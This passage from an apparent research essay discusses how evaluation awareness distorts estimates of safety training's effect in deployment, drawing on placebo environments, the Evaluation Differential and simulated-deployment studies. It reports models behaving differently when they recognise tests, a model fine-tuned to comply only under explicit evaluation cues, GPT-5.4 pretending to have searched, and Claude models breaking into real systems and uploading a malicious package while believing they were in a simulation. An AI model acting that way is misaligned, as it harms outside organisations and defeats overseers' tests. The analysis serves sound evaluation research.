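The developer needs a reason for the chosen range, which can come from evidence about recognition or from placebo environments. For example, if training raises recognition by at most 0.25, and recognition lowers the rate of unsanctioned actions by at most 0.40 at both checkpoints, then the increase in recognition lowers that rate by at most 0.10. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld centre the distribution of the second-route effect on the estimate from the placebo group, and add uncertainty in case the effect differs outside that group. They caution against putting much weight on the corrected point estimate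 and recommend the method as a sensitivity analysis.

The bounds are much narrower when the first stage is strong. With a first stage of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same uncertainty of 0.10 about the second route would leave a range of 1.0 for the rule's effect. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld cite simulations in which a strong instrument with a slight bias could be preferable to a weaker one with less bias. This is a reason for a developer to choose environments where the rule applies often, even if they have a small second-route effect.

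Using several environments can narrow the bounds if the rule's effect is the same in all of them. In the opening example, if the second-route effect is between −0.10 and 0, the bounds on the rule's effect are −0.40 to +0.10 in the environment with the smallest first stage, −0.40 to −0.15 in the next, and −0.40 to −0.23 in the last. Only values from −0.40 to −0.23 fall within all three ranges. These include the true effect of −0.30, which the environments' agreement on −0.40 had seemed to rule out.

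### What to report

An evaluation report should give the total effect and the changes in rule use and recognition for each environment, with standard errors and a plot. Readers can then see whether recognition rose in proportion to rule use, which a single combined estimate would hide. The report should also give confidence intervals for placebo results, as well as significance tests, because the largest second-route effect consistent with the data matters more than whether the data are consistent with no effect.

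The report should also show how the estimate changes under different assumptions. Without sampling error, the results for the opening example would be as follows.

| Analysis | Effect of applying the rule | Assumption about second-route effects |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage least squares (J = 0) | −0.40 | All zero |
| Median | −0.40 | Zero in more than half of the environments |
| Egger regression (intercept = 0) | −0.40 | Unrelated to the first stages |
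| Subtracting placebo twins | −0.30 | The same in each twin as in its original |
| Sensitivity bounds | −0.40 to −0.23 | Between −0.10 and 0 in each environment |

The first three analyses agree because a second-route effect proportional to the first stage affects them all equally. *Height, body mass index, and socioeconomic status* highlights only results that are consistent across its standard and Egger analyses. That is a sensible precaution against some violations, but it would not have detected this one.

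It also helps to report how large a second-route effect would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the single-environment example, the estimate reaches zero if the second-route effect is −0.20, and the 95% interval includes zero once that effect is about −0.14 or more negative. For a reader who thinks recognition could plausibly account for −0.15, the result doesn't show that the rule helps. The developer should register the plausible range before the main runs, because anyone who has seen the results may be tempted to choose a range just narrow enough to keep zero outside the interval.

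## Carrying the estimate from tests to deployment

Even if the exclusion condition holds in every environment and the developer has estimated the effect correctly, the estimate describes only those environments. Users will bring other tasks and tools, and ordinary use may involve a different mix of compliers, the runs in which training makes the model start applying the rule. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that claims about future performance need substantive assumptions connecting the evaluation data to future interactions.

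*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) uses two medical assistants built on the same model to illustrate the problem. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Because both use the same weights, tests of the model alone can't show how the assistants differ. The effect of safety training could also differ between products. For example, training a model to follow a permissions rule would prevent few unauthorised deletions in a product that already blocks them.

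### An effect that appears only in tests

In this invented case, training lowers the probability of an unsanctioned action by 0.40 when the model recognises a test and has no effect otherwise. The checkpoints with and without this training recognise tests equally often. In three environments with recognition rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the effects are −0.36, −0.28 and −0.20, averaging −0.28. If the model mistakes 5% of its ordinary work for a test, the effect in deployment is −0.40 × 0.05 = −0.02, so the average effect in the tests is fourteen times as large as the effect in deployment.

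Even when the exclusion condition holds, training can lower risk much less in deployment than in tests. Suppose training raises rule use by 0.8, but only in runs that the model recognises as tests, and applying the rule lowers the risk by 0.50. If the model recognises 90%, 70% and 50% of runs as tests in the three environments, rule use rises by 0.72, 0.56 and 0.40, and the ratio of the change in risk to the change in rule use is −0.50 in each. J is zero and placebo environments show no change, because training acts only through the rule. The estimate of −0.50 would also be correct in deployment. But if the model takes 5% of deployment runs for tests, the first stage there is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and training lowers the risk by only 0.02. To forecast the benefit, a developer also needs to know how much training changes rule use in deployment.

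The developer could instead plot the effects against recognition and extend the line to 0.05, which gives the correct answer of −0.02. This works only if the line stays straight between 0.5 and 0.05, where the developer has no data. The line is straight if the effect of training depends only on whether a run is recognised, and not on the environment. That may not be true of real work, which could involve longer tasks and more decisions about permissions. If training lowered the risk by 0.10 in unrecognised runs there, the effect in use would be 0.05 × (−0.40) + 0.95 × (−0.10) = −0.115, almost six times the forecast.

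Extrapolation also increases the noise in the estimate. If each of the three effects has a standard error of 0.03, the forecast at a recognition rate of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.07, and its 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.12. Adding one environment with a recognition rate of 0.1 would reduce the standard error to 0.03 and could show that the effect doesn't change linearly with the recognition rate.

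Recognition can realistically be much more common in tests than in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that internal readouts were consistent with recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use the Evaluation Differential. They consider the same task in different contexts, where a context includes the system prompt, the tools and any cues about the setting. Let P_T be the average rate of a behaviour over test-like contexts, and P_D its average over contexts that resemble deployment. Then

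ED = P_T − P_D.

In the worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the differential is −0.20, so it schemes in 25% of deployment runs. If a developer claimed that the deployment rate was at most 10%, the model would pass the test even though the claim was false. Any difference in behaviour between tests and deployment counts towards the differential, whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

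Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that averaged scores cannot identify the differential. Suppose half of an evaluation's runs use test-like contexts and half use deployment-like ones. One model shows the behaviour in every test-like run and in no others, while another shows it in half of the runs in each context. Both models have an average score of ½, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so it cannot be calculated from the average score alone, however many runs are included.

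The developer can avoid this problem by reporting the two contexts separately. Building a context that resembles deployment is harder. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the differential as undetermined for tasks that exist only as tests, such as competitive benchmarks.

They define the differential for a single model, but the consequence for an intervention follows directly. Write 0 for the earlier checkpoint and 1 for the trained one. The effect of training in tests minus its effect in deployment is

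(P_T1 − P_T0) − (P_D1 − P_D0) = (P_T1 − P_D1) − (P_T0 − P_D0) = ED₁ − ED₀.

The test result therefore carries over if the differential is the same before and after training. The following rates of unsanctioned actions are invented. The middle row is the earlier case with a starting rate of 0.50.

| Differential | Rate in tests | Rate in use | Effect in tests | Effect in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
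| Stays at −0.20 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Goes from 0 to −0.26 | 0.50 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.48 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| Goes from −0.20 to 0 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

In the top row, the model behaves much better in tests than in use, but the tests still estimate the effect correctly. In the bottom row, the trained model behaves the same everywhere, but the tests underestimate the benefit by two thirds. A developer who measures the differential only after training can't tell whether the estimated effect is too large or too small.

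In Apollo Research and OpenAI's test of anti-scheming training, reasoning about evaluation affected the rate of covert actions. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore conclude that the published reduction holds for the test conditions but can't by itself establish a reduction in deployment. Estimating the reduction in deployment would require the differential for the model both before and after the training.

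The sign of the differential matters too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* uses a related measure, the Safety Validity Gap, which is the absolute difference between a model's scores in two matched contexts. If the differential changed from −0.10 to +0.10, the gap would stay at 0.10, although the effects in tests and in use would differ by 0.20.

### What test data cannot settle

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a stronger argument that applies even when the evaluator keeps every transcript and reports nothing as an average. It rests on three assumptions:

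- The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of possible interactions.
- The model's behaviour can depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested.
- At least two possible models behave identically in every interaction in that set and differently elsewhere.

The proof compares the probability of any given test transcript under the two models. The evaluator follows the same procedure with both, and both choose each action with the same probability, so the transcript is equally likely under both. No test on this set of interactions can therefore distinguish them. In safety training, for example, one model might have learned to check permissions everywhere, and the other only where something suggests a test.

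The third assumption nearly assumes the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a limit that holds only under certain conditions. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces the kind of model this assumption describes, but such models are easy to build. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit.

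Tests may occasionally include the conditions that reveal the difference. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much this helps. Suppose that some feature of the input, called a trigger, makes a model misbehave. It appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in use. Let L be the difference in harm between inputs with and without the trigger, and m the number of test runs. In the worst case, the expected error of any estimate of harm in deployment is at least

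(δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If the trigger always causes harm and appears in one test input in 100,000 but in 20% of deployment inputs, then the worst-case expected error after 10,000 test runs is at least 4.5 percentage points. About 300,000 runs would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. The worst case involves a safe model and an unsafe one that look the same without the trigger, and the bound does not show how common such pairs are.

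Realistic environments can limit the problem. Santos-Grueiro shows that a model's behaviour can differ between tests and deployment by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the model's observations reveal about which setting it is in. Suppose that tests and real work are equally common, and that the model's observations carry only as much information about the setting as a guess that is right 55% of the time in either one. I is then about 0.005, and the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the guess is right 70% of the time, the limit rises to 41 points. This guess is the best anyone could make from what the model sees, so a model's failure to identify tests when asked does not show that the limit is low.

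### Effect-invariance

Without such realism, a developer needs an assumption about what stays the same between tests and deployment. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023) propose one called effect-invariance in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*. They study how to choose treatments, such as prompts from a health app, for settings where nobody has yet observed the outcomes.

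A set of observed features X is effect-invariant if the treatment has the same average effect in every environment among cases with the same X. For safety training, this is equivalent to writing the average rate of unsanctioned actions in environment e as

ψ(X, T) + ν(X, e),

where ψ is zero for the earlier checkpoint. The baseline ν can differ freely between environments, but the effect of training, ψ, depends only on X. This is weaker than full invariance, which requires the whole distribution of outcomes to be the same in every environment once X is known.

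If the developer knows which features matter, it can weight the effects by how common those features are in deployment. In the earlier example, training changed the risk by −0.24 where permissions were clear and by −0.04 where they were ambiguous, for an average of −0.14 in a suite with equal numbers of each. If permissions are clear in only 10% of real tasks, the forecast effect in deployment is 0.1 × (−0.24) + 0.9 × (−0.04) = −0.06.

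Saengkyongam and colleagues give conditions under which this assumption holds. The outcome must be the sum of a function that includes the treatment and is the same in every environment, and a term that can vary with the environment but doesn't include the treatment. Hidden features can change the treatment's effect, but they must be equally common in every environment and unrelated to the observed features that also change it. For example, if the effect of training fades over long sessions, real sessions are longer than test sessions, and nobody recorded session length, this condition fails and the forecast will be too optimistic.

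As with the J test, the scale used to measure the effect matters, because an effect that is constant across environments as a ratio of risks may vary as a difference in risks.

X can't include recognition, because X has to be fixed before the treatment and training may change recognition. The developer could instead use how often the earlier checkpoint recognises each environment. In the case where training works only in recognised runs, this feature would be enough, because both checkpoints recognise tests equally often.

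Saengkyongam and colleagues test for effect-invariance by fitting a regression with the generalised method of moments and checking whether the treatment's effect varies with the environment after accounting for X. In a simulated example where environments changed the baseline but not the effect, the test of full invariance gave a p-value of 0.01 and the test of effect-invariance gave 0.64.

Such a test can only compare environments where the developer has outcome data. Applying the result to a new environment also requires assuming that any set of features that is invariant in the observed environments is invariant in the new one. Suppose the three invented environments all had a recognition rate of 0.7. Training would have an effect of −0.28 in each, so the test would reveal no problem, even though the effect in deployment would still be −0.02.

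### Simulating deployment

The developer can rely less on that assumption by testing in conditions closer to real use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists this among the main ways to deal with models that recognise tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does it with past conversations.

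In one study, researchers took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a certain user message and had the new model write the next reply. Graders then counted how often the replies contained each type of misbehaviour to forecast the rates after release. After the release, the same graders scored real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026.

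In only 13 cases did the real rate of a type of misbehaviour change by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), while a comparison method, which used prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, was right in 7 (54%). Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the comparison method in 16.

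Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the simulation can predict an intervention's effect, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model. Assuming that rates would not change was a strong baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average, although it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially.

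The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. When they had GPT-5.4 continue its own past conversations, which removes any difference in what users asked, much of the error remained. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly.

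A developer studying an intervention could have both checkpoints continue the same conversations, as OpenAI did with Sol and Astra on past coding tasks. Errors that affect both checkpoints equally would then partly cancel. If the simulation detected only a twentieth of each checkpoint's misbehaviour, the ratio of the two rates would still be correct, but the difference between them would be a twentieth of its true size.

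The simulation also came much closer to real use in how often the model appeared to recognise a test. The figures below are for GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Traditional alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classified the run as a test | At least 98.9% | 5.38% |
| Stated recognition of an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 61.87–76.03% | 0.12% |

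In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Other developers can use such comparisons to find unrealistic tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check on a language model called Beam, which said it recognized a test about as often in the safety data as on deployment prompts, except in the jailbreak evaluation.

Rare behaviour remains difficult to measure. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. Even for a more common behaviour, if training halves a rate of 35 per 100,000, the developer needs about 135,000 conversations per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

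Agentic work is harder still, because an agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and services outside the conversation, and the developer can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A model asked to pick the real continuation chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. This is encouraging, but a realistic continuation can still leave out the rare tool failure that leads a model to delete the wrong files.

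Comparing incident rates in deployment before and after the switch doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the training either. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, possibly in part because OpenAI changed system prompts during deployment. If the earlier checkpoint is safe enough to keep in use, a developer could avoid this problem by running both checkpoints during the same weeks and assigning conversations to them at random.

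### Mistaken belief in being tested

Models sometimes mistake real use for a test. Williams and colleagues report that when their detector mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. If the tasks in the tests match those in deployment, they will raise similar suspicion in both, and the tests can still represent real behaviour. Suspicion caused by the environment, however, may disappear in deployment.

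A model can also make this mistake when its actions do real damage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic initially thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded in a fuller assessment that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

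The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the model's tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

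Anthropic then edited the transcript and let the model continue, which is close to using a cue as an instrument for recognition. At one point, stronger evidence that the environment was real raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the rate of actions outside the permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. A yes-or-no measure of whether the model says the target might be real would not show whether it acts on that possibility.

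An internal research model in another incident responded differently. With no edits, it backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of continuations. The rate rose to 100% when Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the environment was real, and fell to 0% with a statement that it was simulated. A neutral insertion gave 14%, so interrupting the reasoning may itself have had some effect, but the content of the insertion clearly mattered.

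Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But it also suggests that training could make the mistake more common, because many training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is uncertain. Safety training in simulated environments might have the same side effect, and a test suite wouldn't reveal the error, because the model would be right to assume that the tests were simulated.

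When Anthropic tried to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models concluded less often that the situation was simulated, and were less likely to cause severe harm when they did reach that conclusion. But every harmful run by the newer models included a correct statement that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

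To forecast the effect of training in deployment, a developer therefore needs to know how often the model mistakes real work for a test when that work could cause harm. The 5% figure from chat conversations could be far too low for a long agentic task that has become impossible to complete. If the model took 60% of such tasks for tests, the training in the first example of this section would lower the risk there by 0.24 instead of 0.02. If a model instead becomes more reckless when it believes it is being tested, the same mistake would increase the harm.
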